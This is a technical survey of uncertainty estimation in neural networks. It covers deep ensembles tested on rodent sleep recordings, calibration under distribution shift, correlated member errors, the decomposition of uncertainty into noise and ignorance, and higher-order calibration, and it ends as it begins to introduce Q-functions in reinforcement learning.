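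*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds something much narrower, the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. It uses confidence intervals, which need no prior over theories. As with the stop-sign images, 3,000 independent answers without a harmful one would give a 95% upper limit of about 0.1%. That limit applies only to that model and prompt, and depends on correctly judging which answers are harmful. The paper's main contribution is a faster way to find lower limits on the probability of harm, which can refute a claim that a model is safe but cannot support one.

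## Deep ensembles tested on sleep recordings from other laboratories and species

Most developers who want uncertainty estimates from a neural network train the same network several times and compare the results, rather than computing a posterior. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed this method, the deep ensemble, in 2017, and Gillis and Trappenberg call it the gold standard for the quality of its uncertainty estimates. Its reputation comes mostly from image classification. In October 2026, researchers at the Technical University of Denmark and the drug company Lundbeck tested it on recordings of sleeping rodents from other laboratories, including recordings of rats when the training data contained only mice.

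### Why separately trained networks disagree

The networks in a deep ensemble, perhaps five or ten, share one architecture and one training set. They differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples, both chosen at random.

Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training data. If error is pictured as height, the possible weight settings form a landscape with many valleys, or basins, and networks that start with different weights usually end in different basins. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared the predictions of such networks with those of copies of one network saved at several points during training. The copies often had very different weights but made similar predictions, while networks from separate starts made different predictions. Fort and colleagues suggest that this is one reason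 ensembles did better under distribution shift than variational BNNs, which tend to describe a single basin.

Training pushes an ensemble's members to agree only on inputs that resemble the training data, so developers treat disagreement as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

McAfee and Barnes (2025) explain in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, a study of El Niño forecasts, that disagreement also determines how much averaging helps. Suppose two members give an event probabilities of 90% and 50%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, while the ensemble's forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The improvement of 0.04 equals the variance of the two forecasts, and it would be the same if the event had not happened. But the disagreement contains no information about the remaining 0.09, because the ensemble would have made the same error if both members had forecast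 70%.

### Temperature scaling and the 2019 comparison

Temperature scaling is a way to correct overconfidence that takes much less computation. It divides all of a classifier's scores by one constant, called the temperature, which the developer chooses to give the best probabilities on labelled validation data. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the scores gives 88% confidence, and a temperature of 2 lowers this to 73%. The highest score stays the highest, so accuracy doesn't change.

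A temperature that suits the validation data may be wrong elsewhere. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives the error for a simple network that classifies linked items, such as papers that cite one another. If the network is calibrated before the shift, multiplying every score by a factor κ would make its confidence match its accuracy afterwards. When κ is 0.5, answers with 90% confidence (odds of 9 to 1) are right only 75% of the time (3 to 1). A new temperature of 1 ÷ κ, in this case 2, would correct the error, but finding κ normally requires labelled data from the new setting. Bahi's method of estimating κ from unlabelled data halved the calibration error on artificial shifts but was unreliable on five real datasets.

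*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a large comparison of Bayesian and other methods on shifted data. Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both fell as the shift grew. Temperature scaling did little to prevent this, and deep ensembles were generally among the most robust methods. Researchers have since studied shift mostly with artificially corrupted data, but in a new laboratory, the equipment, animals and labelling conventions may all differ at once.

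### From laboratory mice to rats

In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to do sleep scoring. The networks use electrical signals from the brain and muscles to label each four-second window of a recording as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The training set was 169 day-long recordings of ordinary laboratory mice, about 3.5 million windows. Another 36 recordings, from mice that were not in the training set, tested the networks on the same kind of data.

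Five smaller groups of recordings differed from the training data. One consisted of 28 recordings of mice with narcolepsy. The other four came from outside laboratories: two groups of ordinary mice (four and six recordings), one of mutant mice (four) and one of rats (eight). The outside laboratories recorded a second signal from the brain's surface instead of one from deep inside it.

Sørensen and colleagues applied nine approximate Bayesian methods to two architectures, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU. U-Sleep is a convolutional network designed for human sleep, and CNN-GRU adds a recurrent part that carries information from one window to the next. Six of the methods work from a single solution or training run. One of these, SWAG, averages the weights from many points late in the run and samples weights around that average. The other three methods, including the plain deep ensemble and MultiSWAG, each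 combine ten separately started networks. MultiSWAG applies SWAG to each of its ten networks. The table gives the calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

| Network and method | Accuracy, familiar mice | Accuracy, shifted groups | ECE, familiar mice | ECE, shifted groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, single network | 93.8% | 84.6% | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| U-Sleep, temperature scaling | 93.8% | 84.6% | 1.6 | 7.2 |
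| U-Sleep, SWAG | 95.4% | 86.7% | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| U-Sleep, deep ensemble | 95.4% | 89.0% | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| U-Sleep, MultiSWAG | 95.6% | 88.9% | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| CNN-GRU, single network | 94.6% | 86.4% | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| CNN-GRU, temperature scaling | 94.6% | 86.4% | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| CNN-GRU, SWAG | 95.5% | 86.8% | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| CNN-GRU, deep ensemble | 95.1% | 88.0% | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| CNN-GRU, MultiSWAG | 95.5% | 86.8% | 2.0 | 7.2 |

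The methods differed little on familiar mice. On the shifted groups, the ensemble removed more than a quarter of U-Sleep's errors and a smaller share of CNN-GRU's. When Sørensen and colleagues scored the predicted probabilities, MultiSWAG had the best average rank across all groups and both architectures, but it did not consistently beat the plain ensemble. They conclude that much of the benefit comes from averaging over models trained from separate starts.

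A developer who tested the U-Sleep ensemble only on familiar mice could truthfully claim a calibration error of about 2 points. Its error on the shifted groups was more than twice that, and the CNN-GRU ensemble's error was nearly five times its own figure for familiar mice. The shifted figures are averages over groups that differed substantially, and some methods went from overconfident to underconfident. A calibration claim for a new laboratory therefore needs labelled recordings from that laboratory. The study cannot show which change increased the error because, for example, the rats also came from a different laboratory.

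An older program called Spindle was about as accurate as the ensembles, but its probabilities were less well calibrated. It converts the signals into spectrograms, classifies them with one network, and corrects the result with a model of how sleep stages follow one another. Trained on the same mice, it classified 88.6% of windows in the shifted groups correctly, with a calibration error of 8.9 points.

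### Handing over uncertain windows

A laboratory could use the program's scores for windows where its uncertainty is low and have a person score the rest. Sørensen and colleagues tested this by rejecting the most uncertain windows first. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the averaged probabilities are spread evenly over the three stages. They then calculated the error rate among the remaining windows, averaged over every share of windows that could be kept.

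On the shifted groups, rejecting windows at random gave an average error rate of about 15% for a single U-Sleep network. Rejecting windows by the network's own entropy reduced this to 5.4%, and using the ensemble reduced it to 2.7%. For CNN-GRU, the ensemble lowered the average error rate from 5.5% to 3.6%. But these averages include cases where the program keeps very few windows. A detection claim would need the error rate at the share of windows a laboratory intends to keep, and the share of all errors that are in the rejected windows.

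The researchers also tested whether entropy detects three specific problems. The figures are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| What entropy should detect | U-Sleep, single | U-Sleep, ensemble | CNN-GRU, single | CNN-GRU, ensemble | Best of all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recording from a shifted group | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| A window with a signal artifact | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
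| A window on which two human scorers disagree | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The ensembles detected recordings from shifted groups better than single networks did. But if one familiar and one shifted recording are picked at random, the familiar one has the higher entropy about one time in five, even though each recording's entropy is averaged over a whole day. Spindle was the best detector, despite its poor calibration.

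A single U-Sleep network tended to be more confident on windows with artifacts (disturbances in the signal) than on clean ones, and the ensemble distinguished the two no better than chance. One CNN-GRU network with weights averaged along a single training run scored 0.70, compared with 0.57 for an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. An artifact may cause the same error in all ten members, and combining them would then give no warning.

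Two people had independently scored the recordings from outside laboratories, so the researchers could check whether the networks were more uncertain about windows where the scorers disagreed. Single networks' uncertainty matched the scorers' disagreement moderately well, and ensembles barely improved the match. Sørensen and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may reflect ambiguity in the signal or in the scoring rules. Adding more networks that use the same signal would not resolve that ambiguity.

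### What the disagreement measures

An ensemble's entropy can be divided into the average uncertainty of its members, usually taken as aleatoric, and the part due to their disagreement, taken as epistemic. If scorers disagree because the signal is ambiguous, the aleatoric part should be better than the epistemic part at finding the windows they disagree on. It was better for the U-Sleep ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.69, but it did not consistently beat total entropy across all the methods.

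The two parts were about equally good at detecting recordings from shifted groups (0.79 for the aleatoric part and 0.80 for the epistemic part). The aleatoric part may have detected them because signals from other laboratories are more ambiguous, or because epistemic uncertainty raised the members' noise estimates, which would refute the claim that the ensemble separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because nobody knows the true amount of noise in the recordings.

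McAfee and Barnes found a clearer difference between the two parts of the uncertainty in their El Niño forecasts. They trained 100 networks on climate simulations of the years 1850 to 1949 and tested them on simulations running to 2098. As warming changed the inputs, disagreement between the networks rose along with the forecast errors, while the aleatoric estimate became less reliable. Disagreement was a useful warning there, but a safety case cannot claim that an ensemble separates the two kinds of uncertainty if its aleatoric estimate fails when the inputs shift.

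Disagreement among members also omits part of the epistemic uncertainty. The members share the same training data, so they differ only because of random choices in training. A different sample from the same source might have changed all their answers together. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured this by randomly reweighting the training examples to simulate collecting a different sample. They made 25 reweighted versions of most datasets and trained 25 networks on each version, which let them compare the variation between versions with the variation among networks trained on the same version.

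| Dataset | Training examples | Uncertainty from data sampling, as a share of that from training randomness |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 11% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 30% |
| News articles | 120,000 | 37% |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 66% |

The disagreement of an ordinary ensemble was 84% to 98% as large as the part due to training randomness, and it ranked the test cases in nearly the same order. Jain and Bates regard this as theoretical support for ensembles, because training randomness was the larger part in every dataset. But an ensemble would miss roughly a tenth of the combined uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and about 40% on the skin lesions, where the data were scarcest and a mistake could delay cancer treatment. Neither part covers distribution shift, such as a change from mice to rats, because reweighting mouse recordings doesn't produce rat recordings.

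Young also notes that when the training data do not determine a prediction, how much the ensemble's members disagree depends on how widely the developer spreads their random starting weights. Changing that spread can make the ensemble look more or less uncertain even when the data stay the same.

### Members that agree too much

With some kinds of network, the members of an ensemble hardly disagree. Graph neural networks process linked data, such as roads or molecules, by repeatedly combining the information at each point with that of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of five on eight datasets. In well-known image benchmarks, an ensemble gives the correct answers about 20% more probability than a single network does. For graph classification, the gain was below 1%. On two datasets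 that the researchers split so that the test data differed from the training data, errors grew but the gain stayed below 3%.

The worst result came from estimating traffic speeds on roads without sensors. The ensemble's uncertainty was low nearly everywhere, including far from any sensor. Its negative log-likelihood, a score that heavily penalises confident errors, was 2.39, barely better than the 2.51 of a single network. A forecast that gave every road the same average speed and spread scored better, at 1.37, although its speeds were less accurate.

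Vieira and colleagues explain the agreement by smoothing. Combining information from neighbours makes predictions at linked points similar. Define the roughness of a set of predictions as the sum, over all links, of the squared difference between the predictions at the two ends. If every member fits the training points exactly, then:

total variance of the members' predictions ≤ (ρ − E) ÷ λ

Here ρ is an upper limit on the members' average roughness, E is the least roughness a function can have while fitting the training points, and λ is small when some points are poorly connected to the training points.

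Suppose three points lie along a road, and sensors at the outer two both show 60 km/h. A prediction of 60 + x for the middle point has a roughness of 2x², so E is 0 and λ is 2. If the ensemble members' predictions have an average roughness of at most 8, their variance is at most 4 and their standard deviation at most 2 km/h. That limit holds even if a traffic jam has cut the true speed at the middle point to 20 km/h.

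The members had different weights. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights of several members into one network, the resulting network generally performed worse than a single member, as expected if the members had ended in different basins. Ending in different basins therefore does not guarantee that members will make different predictions.

Disagreement can also shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided 24 image classifiers into groups, averaged each group's predictions, and measured the disagreement between the groups. It fell as the groups grew, because averages vary less than individual predictions. For example, if individual predictions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, averages of four independent ones have a standard deviation of 5. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like such a group, because it averages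 over many internal parts. In an experiment with handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less, at about the same accuracy.

The effect on detection is less clear. Disagreement became slightly worse at identifying unfamiliar images in the experiment with groups, but slightly better in the experiment with wider networks, because disagreement on familiar images had shrunk too. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found a similar collapse in several experiments with Bayesian networks and concluded that it does harm detection. Either way, a developer who replaces a network with a wider one should set the alarm threshold again, since an input that exceeded the old threshold may no longer do so.

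Large language models seem to be a partial exception. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides a model's avoidable error into a visible part, which averaging the ensemble's members removes, and an invisible part, which the members share. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size reduces the visible part by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%, according to the fitted curves. Larger models therefore disagree less, but their disagreement accounts for a larger share of the avoidable error. The exact share depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is even for a perfect model.

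This result favours training each model separately from the start, which few developers can afford at the largest sizes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that ensemble members disagree less the longer they share training before branching. Several fine-tuned copies of one language model are therefore a much weaker ensemble than the same number of separately trained models.

### Agreement is not independent confirmation

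A developer could multiply the members' error rates to support a bound claim only if their errors were independent, and in the sleep study they were far from independent. A single U-Sleep network was wrong on about 15% of windows in the shifted groups. If ten such networks made independent errors, a majority vote would be wrong on about 1% of windows at most. The actual ensemble, which averaged probabilities instead of counting votes, was wrong on 11%. Some of these errors may be on ambiguous windows where the human scorers also disagreed, but the members clearly shared most of their mistakes.

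Using different models does not guarantee independent errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several language models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

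Errors matter most to an alarm based on disagreement when the members make the same ones. As *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out, identical wrong answers hide a failure that different wrong answers would expose. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines average wrong agreement as the share of comparisons between two members in which both give the same wrong answer. In its example, five members classify three images. The ten pairs of members give 30 comparisons, of which 12 are wrong agreements, so the score is 0.4.

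How often an ensemble's members agree when the ensemble fails limits what a safety argument like the one for the traffic-sign reader can assume. If all the members give the same wrong answer in three quarters of the failures, an alarm that sounds when their answers differ can catch at most a quarter of them. Separate training data or a different kind of sensor might reduce the shared errors, but a developer would have to measure the reduction. The developer also has to test the ensemble as one system to establish its failure rate, which takes as many failure-free cases for ten members as for one.

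## Separating noise from ignorance when the truth is known

Nobody knew how much noise the sleep recordings contained, so the study could not show whether the ensembles divided their uncertainty correctly between noise and ignorance. In simulated data, researchers set the noise themselves and can compare it with a model's estimate. Such tests, together with several mathematical results, rule out most claims that neural networks can separate noise from ignorance. The remaining claims require data that developers don't usually collect.

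### Two ways to divide uncertainty

For classification, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. A yes-or-no prediction with probability p has an entropy, in bits, of:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the prediction is certain. The standard split applies equally to the members of an ensemble and to weight settings drawn from a BNN's posterior:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members (aleatoric) + remainder (epistemic)

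The remainder, called mutual information, is the average amount someone would learn about the outcome by finding out which member is right. It is zero when all the members agree.

| Predictions of two members | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |

For numerical predictions, the usual measure is variance:

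variance of the combined prediction = average variance the members predict (aleatoric) + variance of their means (epistemic)

Suppose two networks predict that the campus shuttle needs 30 and 34 metres to brake, each with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The aleatoric variance is 9, the epistemic variance is 4, and the total of 13 gives a standard deviation of about 3.6 metres.

Both equations are mathematically correct, but their terms may not measure noise and ignorance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the aleatoric term averages over the model's current beliefs, so ignorance distorts it. If every bias of a coin seems equally likely, the entropy split gives 0.72 bits of noise and 0.28 bits of ignorance. The true noise could be anything from 0 bits, for a two-headed coin, to 1 bit, for a fair one.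 The earlier coin, which must be either two-headed or two-tailed, gets a full bit of ignorance, more than this coin, whose bias could be anything.

### A simulated curve with known noise

*Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) tests the variance split on a simulated curve. For each input x between 0 and 1, the true mean is sin(1 ÷ (5(x + 0.16)³)) and the noise variance is x⁴. Below x = 0.4, the curve oscillates more than seven times, but the standard deviation of the noise is at most 0.16. Above 0.4, the curve is smooth and the standard deviation rises to 1. A method that separates the two kinds of uncertainty should therefore find mostly ignorance below 0.4 and mostly noise above it.

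Their main example is a deep ensemble of ten networks. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, and training minimises:

loss = (outcome − predicted mean)² ÷ (2 × predicted variance) + ½ log(predicted variance)

For any given predicted mean, this loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared distance between the outcomes and that mean. On average, then:

learned variance = true noise variance + (true mean − predicted mean)²

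Suppose the noise at some point is almost zero and all ten networks predict a value 0.5 too low. Each network learns a variance of 0.25, and because their means agree, the variance between the means is close to zero. The split then assigns the whole 0.25 to noise and almost none to ignorance, although nearly all of it comes from the networks' error.

The ensemble failed in this way on the left of the curve. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the shared error to regularisation, the techniques that stop a network from following its training data too closely. Increasing the training set from 50 to 500 points reduced the networks' disagreement, but the ensemble still overestimated the noise in that region.

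Disagreement between the networks wouldn't have corrected the noise estimate either. If five networks predicted means 0.5 too high and five predicted means 0.5 too low, the variance between their means would be 0.25, but each network would still learn a noise variance of 0.25. The split would therefore count the same error twice, once as ignorance and once as noise.

For comparison, the researchers generated 20 training sets and trained ten networks on each. The variation among these 200 networks reflects both random choices in training and the particular sample of data. The table gives averages for training sets of 500 points.

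| Method | Epistemic variance | Bias of the predictions | Error in the noise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 networks on 20 training sets | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.076 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.122 |
| Variational inference | 0.009 | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.008 | 0.119 | 0.163 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.487 | 0.115 | 0.187 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.378 | 0.129 | 1.936 |

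The deep ensemble's epistemic variance was less than a third of the variation among the 200 networks. It corresponds to a spread of about 0.06, smaller than the average bias. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower limits on reducible uncertainty. That advice suits the ensemble, but the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave values about 30 or more times the variation among the networks, so they seem to have overstated the reducible uncertainty.

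The failure is more worrying because a one-dimensional curve is far simpler than a camera image. The same problems also appeared in a real dataset large enough to divide into 100 separate training sets of about 12,000 examples each.

### What each method leaves out

Jiménez and colleagues distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- Approximation error arises when no setting of the network's weights can represent the true relation.
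- Estimation bias is a systematic error that training introduces, for example through regularisation.
- Data uncertainty arises because a different sample from the same source would have produced a different network.
- Procedural uncertainty comes from random choices in training, such as the starting weights.
- Distributional uncertainty comes from distribution shift.

| Method | What its epistemic estimate mainly reflects | What it leaves out |
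|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Procedural uncertainty | The other four sources |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | Procedural uncertainty and some data uncertainty | The rest of the data uncertainty, approximation error, bias and shift |
| Laplace approximation or variational inference | Uncertainty about the weights, often around a single solution | Other solutions that fit the data, approximation error, bias and shift |
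| Distance from the training data | Some distributional uncertainty | Bias, and any division into data and procedural parts |

None of these methods measures approximation error or bias, because both are differences from the truth, which the model doesn't have. A second network trained to predict the first one's errors can detect bias, but it needs examples that the first network wasn't trained on. Jiménez and colleagues recommend that developers of safety-critical systems assess bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and use several complementary methods.

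### Training a network to output its own ignorance

Evidential deep learning is an attempt to avoid ensembles by training a single network to output a distribution over probabilities. If the distribution is centred on 60%, its width is meant to show how uncertain the network is about that figure. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that the loss functions proposed for this purpose don't reward a width that reflects the network's actual uncertainty.

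A typical loss function averages the loss over probabilities drawn from the network's distribution. Suppose the evidence leaves a network undecided between a 40% and an 80% chance of heads. If it gives each value equal weight and the coin lands heads, the average squared loss is (0.36 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.20. If it puts all the weight on 60%, the loss is only 0.16. If the coin lands tails, the loss is 0.40 with equal weights and 0.36 with all the weight on 60%. Unjustified certainty lowers the loss by 0.04 either way, so training pushes the distribution towards a single value, whether the network has seen ten tosses or 10,000.

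Adding a penalty for departing from a prior distribution can prevent this collapse, but then the network's estimate of its ignorance depends largely on the developer's choice of prior and penalty. In the simulated test, the evidential method's noise estimate was off by 0.967 on average, about eight times the deep ensemble's error.

Bengs and colleagues analyse the loss functions that others had proposed, and do not rule out every possible one. But they also identify a more general difficulty, which is that no dataset contains a true level of ignorance to compare with the network's answer, even though repeated outcomes can reveal a true probability.

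### Noise and ignorance estimates that rise together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found the close correlation between noise and ignorance estimates cited earlier. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, they tested the entropy split with twelve methods, including deep ensembles and approximate BNNs. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

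Some correlation between noise and ignorance is legitimate. Ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a network has fewer examples to learn from and should be more ignorant about them. To estimate the size of this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues treated disagreement between human labellers as the true noise and correlated it with the models' epistemic estimates. The correlation was at most 0.45, so the data alone cannot account for a correlation of 0.78.

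Combining two methods gave a less correlated pair of estimates. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images, was used to estimate ignorance, and the output of an ordinary network was used to estimate noise. The correlation between the two was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score detected slightly corrupted photographs better than any other method, and it was unrelated to disagreement between labellers.

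This is promising, but low correlation alone doesn't show that a method separates noise from ignorance, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with noise. The Mahalanobis detector was the only one tuned on the same type and strength of corruption as the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger. The noise estimate was also not very accurate. Its rank correlation with human disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46 for nearly all the methods.

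### Ignorance that more data does not reduce

Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that disappears with enough training data, and measure it by mutual information. Young proves that no classification of uncertainty can always satisfy both the definition and the measure. The proof uses the earlier example, in which a coin flip determines the outcome in one setting and a hidden fact determines it in a new one. Under the entropy split, the entire bit of uncertainty about the new setting counts as epistemic, yet more training data never reduce it. Reclassifying it as aleatoric also fails, because aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible and a single observation from the new setting removes it.

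Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: noise, ignorance that more of the same data would reduce, and ignorance that only a different kind of data would reduce. For example, suppose the outcome in the new setting follows the hidden fact 90% of the time. Ten observations from that setting remove more than 98% of the epistemic uncertainty. But if only one training example in 10,000 comes from that setting, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 7,800 training examples.

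In this version of the example, the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. An ensemble could express this if half its members predicted 90% and the other half 10%, as in the first row of the entropy table. But networks trained on many problems of this kind all learn to predict 50%, so they barely disagree and the split assigns the whole bit to noise. A calibration test would not reveal the mistake, because the outcome does occur half the time across many such problems.

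### Defining the reducible part by the data to be collected

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues propose replacing the two categories with quantities that depend on a specific decision. They define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action, given the model's current predictions. This expected loss is the variance under squared error and the entropy under the logarithmic loss commonly used to train classifiers. The choice between splitting variance and splitting entropy therefore depends on how much each kind of mistake matters.

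The reducible part is how much the uncertainty would fall, on average, if the developer collected more data and updated the model. Calculating it requires a loss function, a learning method and a plan for collecting data. Young's example then contains no contradiction, because collecting more of the same data and collecting data from the new setting are different plans, and the reducible part depends on the plan.

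On this view, mutual information is only an estimate of the reducible part of uncertainty, and it can be very inaccurate when data are scarce. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest estimating the benefit of a limited amount of new data, since nobody can collect an infinite amount. However, a model that predicts this benefit has to simulate the new data, and it may do so badly. They therefore consider evaluation against an external source of truth crucial.

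### Recalibrating the disagreement

Two methods from 2026 use ordinary labelled data to check or adjust the disagreement between ensemble members. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) introduces "epistemic calibration" for yes-or-no predictions. To test it, an analyst groups inputs that receive the same pattern of predictions from the ensemble's members. In each group, the variance of the predictions should equal their average squared distance from the observed frequency.

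Suppose an ensemble of two networks assesses two equally large groups of patients. In the first group, one network predicts a 90% chance of illness and the other 10%, and 80% of the patients are ill. In the second, both networks predict 50%, and 20% are ill. The ensemble is calibrated in the ordinary sense, because its average prediction is 50% for every patient and half of all the patients are ill. But it fails Hoarau's stricter test, because the variance of the predictions differs from their average squared distance to the true illness rate. The variance is 0.16 and the average squared distance 0.25 in the first group, compared with 0 and 0.09 in the second.

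A method can pass this test without separating noise from ignorance. If half the patients in a population are ill and every network predicts 50% for everybody, both figures are zero, even if a better network could identify every ill patient. Results also depend on how well a model suits its task. A simple Bayesian model was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense on artificial data that matched its assumptions, but it was among the worst of the Bayesian and ensemble methods on CIFAR-10.

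*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the two parts of an ensemble's uncertainty separately. It divides every member's scores by one constant, as in temperature scaling, and multiplies each member's distance from the average score by another. It uses the pair of constants that gives the best probabilities on labelled calibration data.

Suppose two members give "ill" a lead over "healthy" of 1 and 3 points. Their average probability of illness is 84%. Doubling each lead's distance from the average lead of 2 changes the leads to 0 and 4, which lowers the average probability to 74%. If both members had given a lead of 2, the second constant would have changed nothing. This constant can make an ensemble less confident where its members disagree without affecting its confidence where they agree, which a single temperature cannot do.

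On twelve text-classification datasets, JUCAL lowered the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% compared with the best existing methods. Ensembles of five models adjusted with JUCAL usually beat temperature-scaled ensembles of 50. This is good evidence that JUCAL improves the overall probabilities.

The evidence that JUCAL separates noise from ignorance is weaker. With ten times as much training data, the epistemic estimates of the 50-model ensembles fell on all six tasks, while the aleatoric estimates showed no consistent decline. But in the simulated test, the deep ensemble's epistemic estimate also fell as data was added, even where all its networks were still wrong. JUCAL can't correct an error the networks share, because it multiplies their disagreement by a constant, and the result is still zero when they all agree.

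### Two labels for each input

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) shows that a second independent label for each input provides the missing information. In its example, a model predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast, and gives 50% for a large group of scans. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one label per scan, half the labels are "cast" in both cases, so the data look the same.

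If two doctors independently label every scan, they disagree on half of the scans when every scan is ambiguous and on none when every scan is clear. If p is the probability that a doctor recommends a cast for a particular scan, two doctors disagree on that scan with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single label. The average noise is therefore half the disagreement rate.

Suppose two doctors label 1,000 scans from the group, recommend a cast half the time, and disagree on 200 scans. The average noise is 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.11. The total variance is 0.25, so the remaining 0.15 comes from differences between scans that the model treats as the same.

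A model has higher-order calibration if it correctly predicts this whole mixture of probabilities for every such group. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the model's aleatoric estimate then equals the true noise, averaged over all inputs that receive the same prediction. The proof makes no assumptions about how the data arise. A developer can test or correct an existing ensemble or BNN in the same way. Two labels per input are enough if noise is measured by variance, but other measures, such as entropy, may need more.

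However, the labels must be independent. If the second doctor sees the first one's answer, the disagreement rate will be too low and some noise will look like ignorance. The method also measures only the noise in what the labels record. Two opinions about a cast show how much doctors differ, but not how unpredictably the bone heals. A similar calculation with the two sets of human scores in the sleep study could test the ensembles' noise estimates, if the scorers' mistakes were independent.

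### Separation claims that survive

None of these methods justifies claiming that a model has correctly divided its uncertainty about a single input into noise and ignorance. Even with higher-order calibration, the division is guaranteed to be correct only on average over a group of inputs, and those inputs must come from the population on which the developer collected the labels.

A developer can still make a claim about the average noise in a stated population if it has at least two independent labels for each input in a representative sample. These labels also support a claim about ignorance that doesn't depend on disagreement between networks. On average, a model's Brier score equals the noise plus the squared error of its probabilities. If the noise in a set of scans is 0.10 and the model scores 0.14, the remaining 0.04 is due to the model's own errors, including any that all the members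 of an ensemble share. To make either claim about a new hospital, the developer would need pairs of labels from that hospital.

Narrower claims about the sources of ignorance need different evidence. To show how much predictions vary because of random choices in training, a developer has to repeat training several times. To show how much they depend on the particular sample of data, the developer needs several separate training sets, or one large enough to divide. A claim that 1,000 more scans from one hospital would improve the Brier score by 0.02 requires training on a trial batch from that hospital and testing on other scans held back from there.

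Some outcomes, such as whether a patient survives an operation, can be observed only once. A developer can therefore check the estimated noise directly only in a simulation, and then has to show that the simulation matches real patients.

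## An ensemble of value functions in reinforcement learning

Researchers often train reinforcement-learning programs, called agents, in a simulator. They can restart it from the same situation as many times as they like to measure how random an outcome is, which a hospital usually cannot do. An agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Many agents base this choice on a Q-function, which predicts the total reward from taking a given action in a given state. Disagreement between several Q-functions indicates how uncertain that prediction is.

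### Learning from later estimates

For a given policy, the Q-function is defined as:

Q(s, a) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. It receives reward r₀ for the first action, r₁ for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Suppose a warehouse robot makes a delivery in three actions and receives its only reward, 10, for the last one. If γ is 0.9, the last action is worth 10, the second 9, and the first 8.1.

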